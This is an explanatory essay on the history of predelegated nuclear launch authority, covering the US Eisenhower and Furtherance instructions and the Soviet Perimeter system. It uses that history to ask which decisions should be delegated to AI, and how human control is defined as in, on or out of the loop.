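# Which decisions should never be delegated to AI: what the history of predelegated nuclear authority shows

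## What does it mean to delegate a decision in advance?

Predelegation is permission given in advance for a subordinate to take a decision that normally belongs to a superior, if stated conditions arise. For centuries, naval captains sailed with orders about what they might do once nobody at home could reach them, as Feaver and Geers note in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. The most serious use of predelegation came in the Cold War, when American presidents secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons without a fresh order, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on a launch order after the country's leaders were dead. Predelegation matters again with AI because anyone who sets up software to act alone is also making a decision in advance, for a situation nobody has yet seen.

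Suppose that in the late 1950s nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil, and the general who ran Strategic Air Command, the US Air Force's long-range nuclear force, could not reach Washington. He would not know whether the president was dead or only cut off. Waiting could mean losing the bombers still on the ground, but sending them would mean fighting a nuclear war on one officer's word. Eisenhower's government wrote down in advance what the general could do. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains an instruction for when a nuclear attack has "in fact occurred", procedures approved by the president have confirmed it, and the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers.

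### Four parts of one decision

The general's decision has four parts, though it may look like a single yes or no. The parts are writing the rule that links a condition to a permitted action, judging whether the condition has arisen, carrying out the action, and recalling it if that is still possible. Different people can be responsible for each part.

Whether a strike can be recalled after launch depends heavily on the weapon. The Joint Chiefs' parallel instruction for the Atlantic, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the commander to warn crewed retaliatory forces that an order to turn back might reach them before they got to the target area. Nobody can recall or abort a missile after launch, according to NTI's *Nuclear Use Authority*.

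| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who judges that its conditions are met | Who carries it out | Who can recall it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | The president | The president | The forces | The president |
| Succession | The next person in the legal line | The same person | The forces | The same person |
| Devolution | The next person in the military chain | The same person | The forces | The same person |
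| Predelegation | The president, beforehand | The commander | The commander's forces | The commander, or the president once contact returns |
| Decision support | The president | The president, relying partly on software | The forces | The president |
| Full automation | A person, beforehand | Sensors and software | Machines | Anyone who can still reach an off switch, if there is one |

Succession passes the whole office to the next person in the legal line, which in the United States runs from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then the cabinet. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to manage a nuclear war, and one attack might kill many of them. Devolution instead passes command down the military chain, from the president to the defence secretary and then to the highest-ranking officer left,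 though some writers use the term for any automatic handover to another institution. Devolution is faster than succession, but its legal basis is weak, and it could leave the country with what Feaver and Geers call "multiple presidents" if an official who had lost contact regained it and then lost it again. Predelegation gives away much less than either, because the commander receives only one power, under conditions the president can make as strict as he or she likes.

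Decision support is software that selects, summarises or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. If a president uses it, the president's judgement depends on what the software shows and leaves out, so part of that judgement passes to the software without anyone formally delegating it.

In both full automation and predelegation, a person writes the rule before the event. Under predelegation, though, an officer still judges how the rule applies when the event comes. Eisenhower wanted his commanders to agree on "the letter and the spirit" of his instructions, which makes sense only if he expected them to meet situations that the letter didn't fit. Feaver and Geers agree that a workable rule has to leave some flexibility, but they are uneasy about it because nobody wants much latitude around nuclear weapons. An officer can at least consider what the president would have wanted,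 and much of the argument about AI is over whether software can do anything comparable.

### Who may give the order

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders nuclear weapons into use or holds them back. American doctrine uses "command and control" more narrowly, for the president's exercise of authority, and calls the apparatus that makes this possible "NC3", with communications as the third C. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the first as the ways and the second as the means. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, lists five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces afterwards. A rule that protects only the decision would still allow AI in the other four.

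The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the apparatus includes as many as 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, all of which have to work during and after an attack. These systems also help people judge whether an attack is happening. To do this, the warning network compares two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites.

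In the United States, the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule called sole authority. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing on launch authority. Officers must obey an order only if it is legal, but the Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

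If the sensors picked up an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other officers, who would describe the attack and the options. The president would choose from a book of prepared war plans or, if there were time, ask for a new one, then prove his or her identity with codes from a card and send the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which would carry it out. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that, after the time needed for the mechanical steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to take everything in and decide.

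The legal basis for the president's authority to order nuclear use is thinner than one might expect. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the written policy to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper leaving the decision to the president, and notes that the Defense Department reaffirmed it as recently as 2024. The Congressional Research Service treats the power as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, is less sure, because the Constitution splits military power between the president and Congress, and no statute sets out who may order nuclear use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covers only the transfer of weapons from civilian to military custody. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to hold the decision, but that "history had given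 him this power."

Wellerstein argues that predelegation is not a breach of sole authority, though it can look like one, because somebody must hold an authority before passing it down. An Eisenhower-era policy paper, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, on the site The President and the Bomb, left it to the president to determine any authorisation "given in advance". On that reading, only the president can decide who else may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

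Sole authority creates an obvious target. Decapitation is an attack that kills a state's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Even an unharmed president can't order anything without a working line of communication. Every arrangement in the table for acting without the president is partly a response to the fear of decapitation.

### Always, never, and under civilian control

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the underlying conflict the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when properly ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used otherwise. Most safeguards for one goal weaken the other. A permissive action link, for instance, hinders a rogue crew because it is a lock inside the weapon that stops it from arming until someone enters a code, but it also hinders a loyal crew that never received the code.

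Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary arms. The Truman administration assumed that officers would be more willing than civilians to use the bomb in a war, and Wellerstein thinks this was probably correct at least through the 1960s.

Predelegation favours "always" at the expense of the other two demands because it is meant to work when no message gets through. The commander can't depend on a code from Washington and must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order. A commander who breaks the terms of the delegation can therefore issue an unauthorised order that looks genuine to everyone below.

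*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons, which is legal or political, from the ability to use them, which is physical. In most nuclear states, the people with the authority rank much higher than the people with the ability. These states also divide the ability, usually with a rule that two people must act together. Predelegation gives the same commander both authority and ability. Two-person rules further down give little protection against that commander, because both people would see a valid order.

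Feaver and Geers argue, correctly, that predelegation both strengthens and weakens civilian control. The elected president writes the rule and keeps the legal authority, but an officer judges whether the situation it describes has arrived. An officer afraid of losing the weapons may judge differently from a civilian who would accept losses to keep a war from spreading.

States have settled these conflicts in different ways. Assertive control keeps the ability to use weapons with top leaders, so a force that loses contact with them cannot fire. Delegative control gives that ability to lower-level commanders, so a force that is cut off can still fire. Specialists say that assertive control "fails safe" and delegative control "fails deadly".

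Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that sorting countries into these two categories has held the subject back. Every state hands its forces the physical ability to launch at some point before a weapon is used, so the useful question is when. According to Narang, the United States did much of this in peacetime during the Cold War, Pakistan would probably do it early in a crisis, and China seems prepared to wait until after a nuclear strike on it. Tight control in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of tight control in war, and the same caution applies to promises about AI that governments make in peacetime.

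### In, on and out of the loop

People who argue about AI weapons distinguish three levels of human control. A human is in the loop if a person must select and authorise each target, according to the Pentagon definition used in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human is on the loop if the weapon acts without human input but a person can step in and stop it. A human is out of the loop if no person has any part in the action once the system is on.

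These terms correspond to the four parts of a decision. A person in the loop judges each case. A person on the loop has given up that judgment but keeps a power of recall, which matters only if there is time to use it. People out of the loop have only written the rule and put it into effect.

The Pentagon classifies weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous, categories that correspond only roughly to having a human in, on or out of the loop. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, but the selection can be a group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests this with a swarm of drones sent after a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier.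 By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the question is whether the operator's selection still covers a lone tank behind a barn. Predelegated nuclear authority raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a rule written in advance may have to be applied in a situation its writer didn't foresee.

The hardware also doesn't determine which category a weapon falls into. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The same drone could work either way, and whoever fields it decides which. The official wording is also changing. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and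 review it every year after that.

For nuclear weapons the phrase is even less precise, because many people are involved between a radar return and a launch. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have pledged human control, but they may mean control over any of the four parts.

### Why look to nuclear history?

Feaver and Geers give three reasons why governments turned to nuclear predelegation. An attack could come very fast, it could come as a surprise, and only specially trained people could handle the weapons. They extend the comparison to cyber defence, where the damage may be done before a commander has gathered any evidence. They suggest that an automated response might be the cyber counterpart of a commander's authority to respond. The same pressures apply to AI more widely. If the person in charge would be too slow to decide, somebody has to write a rule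 beforehand for an event that no one has experienced.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay in AI Frontiers, identifies two ways AI could matter in a nuclear decision: a leader asks it for advice, or has already handed the decision to a machine. It describes both as among the least likely things a government could do. The Cold War record casts doubt on part of this view, because presidents secretly delegated conditional nuclear authority, though to senior officers and not to a machine. For nuclear weapons, decision support is a nearer prospect than delegation to AI. General Anthony Cotton, while head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures, but thought it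 would almost certainly enter neighbouring systems.

No commander ever used predelegated nuclear authority, because the extreme scenarios it was meant for "never came to pass", in Feaver and Geers's words. Historians can study how presidents wrote the rules and what they feared, but they have no uses of the authority to judge as good or bad. For the same reason, decades without a disaster are weak evidence that the rules were safe.

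Secrecy is the other limit. In the State Department's published version of the Strategic Air Command memorandum, the sentence about a confirmed attack breaks off where the commander's permitted action should follow, and the paragraph on operational limits is blank. The National Security Archive, a private research group, first asked for Eisenhower's instructions in 1993 and won their release in April 2001 (Burr 2001). When a heavily censored batch of related papers came out in 1998, the Clinton White House would not comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of predelegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Almost twenty years later, Feaver and Geers could find no public answer to whether any American commander still held such authority.

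## What nuclear authority did American presidents hand to commanders?

The first order to use atomic weapons was open-ended. In July 1945 the Army's deputy chief of staff sent General Carl Spaatz a directive to drop a bomb on one of four Japanese cities when the weather allowed, and to drop more as soon as the project staff had them ready. The bombing of Nagasaki therefore needed no new order. Knight-Boyle notes that the directive cited the approval of the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, and that Truman had not initiated it. After Nagasaki, Truman forbade further atomic bombing without his express authority, which Burr (2025) attributes to his shock at the civilian deaths. Presidential control of nuclear weapons began with this withdrawal of a standing permission, though Truman's successor was granting new ones within eleven years.

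### From air defence to retaliation

Eisenhower started with air defence. In April 1956 he authorised the use of atomic weapons against attacking aircraft over the United States, its territories and the coastal zones in which aircraft had to identify themselves. This is the easiest kind of nuclear predelegation to defend. Feaver and Geers give two reasons: an air-defence weapon is useful only for a very short time, and it would explode mainly in American and Canadian airspace, so a mistake would put less pressure on the other side to escalate than a bomb exploding on its own soil would.

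The wider permission took longer. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a February 1957 draft that let a commander act if he could not get a decision from the president or if he judged that there was no time to get one. The second condition is much looser, because it could apply even when the president was alive and reachable by telephone. The draft ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president.

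In mid-May 1957, State Department officials Smith and Bowie advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept predelegating nuclear authority to the head of Strategic Air Command in case a nuclear attack cut off the president (*Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1957). Eisenhower approved the new authorisation on 22 May. It added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad against Soviet or Chinese forces, and response to a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

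The authorisation changed nothing for the commanders at first. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, explained the following year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that it would take effect only after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. His memorandum analyses the draft that the two departments submitted in August 1958.

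The departments had disagreed about allies. At a meeting in June 1958, Dulles warned that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear operations or try to expel American forces. He also saw a great political advantage in the president keeping control, though he did not press the point. Eisenhower thought that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. To reduce the risk of a leak, he let only six or seven commanders read the instructions and made each certify that he had shown them to nobody else. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording himself.

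Eisenhower approved a first version in January 1959. Separate instructions for individual commanders followed around the end of that year, and he was still revising the main text in May 1960, three years after the original authorisation.

### What the clauses allowed

The officers who held this power, called "Authorizing Commanders", ran the largest military commands, including Strategic Air Command and the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Feaver and Geers count up to seven of them between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, all three- or four-star officers. If the United States came under nuclear attack, the secretary of defence could also order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

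The 1957 authorisation allowed nuclear authority to pass, where necessary, as far down as the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no further. The National Security Archive recounts that in December 1958 Eisenhower objected to letting it reach even an officer such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without specific presidential approval. Practice may have been looser. According to a passage about the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, reposted on the site Weapons and Warfare, some four-star commanders passed the authority to their own subordinates. That account is second-hand, but Eisenhower's objection doesn't rule it out, since it shows only what he wanted.

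The instructions defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat to the United States or major American forces. For forces abroad, the attackers had to show an "evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". Lay found several places where the August 1958 draft lowered this apparently high threshold.

The draft gave a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged as one example of an attack. Lay presumed that the drafters considered this enough evidence of hostile intent, though one submarine falls far short of a major assault. Another clause let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether, during fighting in the Middle East, it might belong to a country in the region. A third clause allowed commanders defending forces abroad to use nuclear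 weapons against every part of the attacking force, including parts inside the Soviet bloc. Lay noted that, with long-range weapons, this kind of defence might amount to retaliation.

Commanders could also use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on American forces abroad. If Warsaw Pact troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself. Eisenhower had reservations about this, Burr writes, but it fitted his idea of deterrence and NATO's plans at the time, which relied on early nuclear use in a major European war.

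Many of these weapons would have taken off from allied territory or exploded on or near it. The 1957 authorisation had required the consent of the country concerned for one category of use. By August 1958 the condition had become "applicable agreements or understandings, if any", a phrase that also appears in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*. Where no agreement or understanding existed, the clause required no consent. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a summary, prepared by officials in 1961, that listed "no limitations" on American nuclear use in West Germany, South Korea or Okinawa. West Germany, the host country with the most to lose from a nuclear battle in central Europe, therefore had no say under this clause. Britain, by contrast, had an agreement that its prime minister must approve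 the use of British bases.

A commander defending against an attack could act without first trying to reach Washington if there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. Retaliation would normally wait for the president's order, because the instruction to the head of Strategic Air Command was based on the assumption that the president would know about as much as the Defense Department about the size and origin of a nuclear attack on the United States. Each commander also had to make sure that nobody assumed the delegated authority "through accident or misinformation".

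The Atlantic commander's version contains a more troubling step, which let him assume that the United States was under attack once he had established that communication was impossible. He first had to use every possible means of communication, all prepared in advance, to find out whether an attack had occurred. The section on retaliation refers back to a procedure in the preceding section for confirming a nuclear attack, and this appears to be the one. If so, a very thorough communications failure could have counted as confirmation even if Washington was intact. However, the State Department's published text has large gaps around this passage, and the missing lines may have required more evidence.

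The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or someone entitled to act for him. Feaver and Geers accept this in principle but doubt that it would have worked smoothly in a fast-moving crisis. An officer who had already begun a nuclear campaign would have had to hand it over midway to a leader who had not been involved at the start.

### Four emergencies, in order of danger

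On 23 September 1964, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the instructions then in force for President Johnson. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* is the clearest account of how those instructions fitted together, and it describes four emergencies.

| Emergency | Duty to reach the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
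| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or from space | None, if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |
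| Nuclear attack on the United States, once it has happened | Every effort | The Soviet Union, by strategic attack |

Commanders had the most freedom where the weapons would kill the fewest civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a much less serious decision when they would hit only military forces. The third row also suggests that somebody had dealt with one of Lay's objections, because commanders could no longer respond to an attack on forces abroad by striking Soviet territory.

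This is a sensible way to grade a delegation, but it measures only the damage where the weapon goes off. A nuclear weapon used against a Soviet submarine in mid-ocean might kill no civilians and still start a war that kills most of them. The delegation in the second row allowed a commander to use one before the submarine had fired, if he judged that it was about to. In its commentary, the National Security Archive raises a related doubt about the third row: nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would accept a nuclear war confined to forces in Europe, and its leaders' public statements suggested that it would not.

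The qualification in the third row relaxed the duty to call the president for a commander who was about to lose his forces. He would be most tempted to use nuclear weapons at that moment, which is also when a civilian might most want to stop him.

### Furtherance

By March 1964 the instructions were code-named Furtherance, and on 4 March the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson on an updated, simplified version. A military aide's notes of the meeting deal mainly with who would take over if nobody could find the president. The vice president would, followed by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. But the country had no vice president in early 1964, and the Speaker of the House was next in the legal line, as Burr (2012) points out in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*. The people at the meeting had moved from presidential succession to the devolution of military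 command, apparently without remarking on the change.

McNamara reviewed the instructions and recommended them, adding one observation that censors removed from the released copy. Johnson approved them on 26 March, on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as those Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had kept.

On 14 October 1968, between discussions of Vietnam, Johnson's advisers came back to him about Furtherance. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) fill about a page. Under the existing orders, if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing, the response was a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China. It made no difference which of them had attacked. Clark Clifford, who had succeeded McNamara, proposed three changes:

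- Commanders could strike one country without striking the other, and could limit the response, because the attack might be small or accidental.
- They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, where the plan had called for nuclear ones.
- They would receive two documents where they had previously had one. The second, Burr explains, was a reference guide to American nuclear agreements with other countries.

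Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

The Joint Chiefs estimated in 1961 that the full force in the first unified American war plan would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. The plan had changed by 1968, so these are not estimates for Furtherance. Still, an officer who obeyed the old orders after one accidental Soviet launch would also have attacked China, a country of several hundred million people that had no part in the launch.

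Burr reads the notes to mean that a conventional attack would also have triggered the full strike on both countries. He may be right, but the notes list the conventional case separately and do not give the size of the nuclear response to it.

The released papers don't explain why the orders included China, but the history of the war plan offers a likely answer. The first plan, drawn up in 1960, was a single massive attack on the whole communist bloc. General David Shoup, who led the Marine Corps, called it "unfair" to include China if China had done nothing. A revised plan soon let the president withhold the attack from a particular country. But withholding required an order from the president, and Furtherance was for use when there was no president to give one. Burr concludes that the 1964 instructions apparently contained no explicit exemption for China. If so, the option to spare China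 was unavailable under Furtherance.

Bundy's 1964 summary described the retaliation for an attack on the United States as a strategic attack on the Soviet Union and did not mention China. Either somebody widened the orders between 1964 and 1968, which seems unlikely given the direction of policy, or the summary Johnson read left out one of the two countries he had authorised his commanders to destroy.

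### What secrecy did to review

Bundy wrote that summary during an election campaign. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, had talked publicly about commanders' advance authority over nuclear weapons, and Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle on 16 September that he alone controlled their use. Six days later Bundy told him that this was inaccurate and left him open to "the charge of deception". Bundy preferred a statement acknowledging that presidential instructions already existed for some very specialised contingencies, but Johnson never made one.

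Such a statement would have given Congress and the press something to ask about without revealing the target list. Outsiders had a few hints. General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command after Curtis LeMay, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons, but the conditions, which were the important part, stayed hidden. Feaver and Geers add that presidents should publish their delegations of authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons.

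Secrecy also blocked review inside the government. According to Burr, even the people who wrote top-secret studies of the command system's vulnerability could not freely discuss the advance authorisations. Their job was to work out what would happen if an attack cut off the president, but they had to leave out the orders that would then apply.

Two presidents who might have caught the problem approved the arrangement largely because a predecessor had. Kennedy kept it because he did not want to go against a major military decision by Eisenhower, the general who had commanded D-Day. Johnson cited both men when he approved it.

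Secrecy only partly explains why the rule lasted until the final months of Johnson's presidency. A list of the files in Johnson's presidential library shows that officials at the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department exchanged papers on Furtherance from 1965 to 1967. Some of the people who knew about the rule were well placed to object, including McNamara, who had recommended the orders in 1964 and was the government's best-known advocate of flexible nuclear options. The library has withheld most of those papers, so nobody outside government can tell whether the officials missed the problem, argued over it or put it off. Secrecy did keep the number of possible objectors small, and it spared all of them from having to defend the rule to anyone else.

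### After 1968

The Pentagon briefed the commanders on the new orders in November 1968. For the four commanders with the greatest nuclear responsibilities, the instructions also covered how "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable.

The record is less complete after that. Nixon's administration inherited Furtherance, and the released papers do not show whether the administration changed anything important. Feaver and Geers report a plan in 1976 to revoke some or all of the predelegated authority. In 1978, a Defense Department advisory panel concluded that a president who was in Washington when an attack came could either stay and command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, but could not do both. American planners were still discussing predelegation in the 1980s as one answer to decapitation.

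Historians learned of the instructions slowly. The first published reference that Burr knows of appeared in 1983, Eisenhower's instructions were released in 2001, and the notes on China followed in 2012. The Defense Department apparently objected to releasing the 1959 instructions in full because some passages related to war plans still in effect in 2001.

There is a little evidence about more recent practice. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) describes an internal email from December 2017 that based authority over nuclear release on the laws of presidential succession. This suggests that succession has become the official response to the loss of a president. A secret delegation could still exist alongside it, since the succession laws were also in force while Furtherance was in effect.

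### Why accept the risk?

The political scientist Peter Roman asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up control over something so important and accepted greater danger by doing so. His 1998 article "Ike's Hair Trigger", written just before the main documents came out, was still the basic study of Eisenhower's decisions when Burr published the instructions three years later. Burr attributes the decision partly to Eisenhower's temperament. Eisenhower trusted his commanders, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would need the instructions because he did not believe Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction.

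Feaver and Geers make the strategic case that predelegation defeats a decapitation strike, because killing the president no longer disarms the country. The permission is narrow and lapses when contact returns. Predelegating by sealed letter also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network able to survive every conceivable attack would cost a fortune, if engineers could build one at all.

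They also argue that the commander's action is legal because the instructions stand in for the order the president would presumably have given. Furtherance shows that an action can be legal even if the president would not have ordered it. Johnson had signed the orders, so a commander who carried them out would have acted on presidential authority. But Johnson was averse to using nuclear weapons, and it is very hard to believe that he would have chosen to destroy China in response to a Soviet accident. That decision would have been made years earlier, by whoever wrote the war plan.

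Part of the strategic benefit also depends on the enemy knowing about the delegation. An attacker who has never heard of it may still think that killing the president will prevent retaliation. Feaver and Geers recognise that some disclosure strengthens deterrence, but too much helps an enemy defeat the system. Eisenhower chose almost total secrecy, which protected his alliances but gave up much of the deterrent value.

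The first argument against predelegation is that it relies entirely on the commander's integrity, because his subordinates could not recognise an unauthorised order. Feaver and Geers think the nuclear forces work hard to ensure that integrity, but a subtler danger is an honest officer who understands the rules differently from political leaders. In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviet Union massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Eisenhower later approved instructions that allowed retaliation only after a nuclear attack had happened. LeMay also came to believe that he had gained the authority to act if Washington was destroyed. Feaver and Geers warn that political leaders and officers can come to understand the doctrine differently for years, each side sure that it is right, and find out only in a crisis.

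Eisenhower saw this danger, and in November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, then the deputy defence secretary, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions in the same way. That could reduce misunderstanding, but it could not help with events that nobody had imagined. Feaver and Geers ask how specific such orders should be when the people writing them can only dimly picture the situation, and there may be no good answer. Such orders can be too loose, as with Lay's unidentified aircraft, or too rigid, as with Furtherance, which set a fixed response to any attack.

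One of the safeguards also weakened over time. The commanders' authority expired when contact with the president was restored. This was valuable when the main weapon was a bomber with hours to fly, because the president could still recall it. By the late 1960s the United States had built its land-based force around 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which could not be recalled after launch.

The case for predelegation is therefore much stronger for air defence than for retaliation, and it depends heavily on how much attention a president gives to the wording. Eisenhower worked on his instructions for three years. Kennedy saw the booklet on 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration, in a briefing that also covered the emergency documents awaiting his signature, the bunkers, and the plans for moving his family.

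## How did the Soviet Union and other states prepare to strike without their leaders?

Soviet leaders also feared decapitation, but they were less willing than American presidents to share authority with their generals. They kept nuclear weapons under central control from the beginning (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). For the first decade, the weapons were stored as components by the industry that made them. Even the general secretary of the Communist Party almost certainly couldn't order a launch alone.

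In the 1960s Soviet planners assumed that a crisis would leave the high command enough time to send orders or, if necessary, delegate launch authority. Then a government commission recommended a "deep second strike", in which the Soviet Union would absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Missiles in hardened silos could not retaliate unless the order to fire reached them, so engineers had to design a command system that would work during a nuclear attack.

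By the late 1970s Soviet leaders feared that nobody would be left to give the order to strike. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, linked this fear to the Pershing II missiles that NATO was preparing to put in Europe (interview with Daily Kos, 2009). Vitalii Kataev, a defence official on the party's Central Committee, explained the reasoning in testimony gathered around the end of the Cold War (*Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*). The Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so he concluded that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

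Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was meant to solve this problem. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich had shown that a radio signal could get out of a command post inside a mountain before he was assigned to perfect Perimeter, which was then troubled and partly automatic. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from him.

### From peacetime to launch

Russia has never published a full description of Perimeter. The sequence below combines Podvig's account with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a book he edited in 2001.

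1. In peacetime the combat systems are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. When the early-warning system raises an alarm, the top political and military leaders hold a conference call on a secure network. If they agree, they use their "nuclear suitcases" to send a preliminary command. This connects the channels that carry launch orders, and it authorises at least one reserve command post to fire under certain conditions. In a severe crisis, leaders could send it before any alarm.
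3. Detectors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Former Soviet officials mentioned sensors for ground shocks, light, radiation and air pressure.
4. Other equipment checks for contact with the supreme commander. The reserve post has to establish that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
5. Officers in the bunker, three or four of them in Hoffman's account, work through a checklist. If every condition holds, they can issue the launch order with the post's own codes.
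6. Command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters. For 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields, and missiles in silos can launch without any action by their crews.

These conditions were stricter than the American ones in two ways. Under Furtherance, a commander could use nuclear weapons before any had exploded on American soil, and the permission was always in force. Perimeter required both a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and a decision by the leaders, during the crisis, to switch it on.

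The last step was less cautious, because the command rockets bypassed everyone between the bunker and the silo. This protected the order against broken cables and dead officers, but it also removed anyone further down who might have noticed a mistake. An American general's order still had to pass through bomber crews and missile officers, who might at least have questioned it.

Soviet designers took the risk of an unauthorised launch seriously. One told Podvig that the command system was supposed to make such a launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could have measured whether the finished system met this design target.

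### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a New York Times article, the American nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair (1993) wrote that the General Staff had started the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock code, which allowed the station to act on its own.

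The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of a group of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula, in Russia's far east.

Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, a less reliable account on a military website, agrees on the month of the test and the type of missile that received the order, but it identifies the command rocket as a 15A11, whereas Blair describes a converted SS-20. It says Perimeter began combat duty in January 1985, two months after the test.

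The exercise showed that a rocket could launch a missile thousands of kilometres from Moscow without help from the missile's crew. It couldn't test whether sensors alone would have started the process, because the General Staff began the exercise and there was no nuclear explosion to detect.

### Did anyone in the bunker have to decide?

Blair described a system that could launch almost by itself. Once the General Staff had activated the radio station, electronic devices would register the loss of contact and the nearby explosions, then assemble and transmit a launch order. A small team had to be there to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", but everything else was automatic, and by his account the team had no decision to make.

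Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on American officials who confirmed key details. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible.

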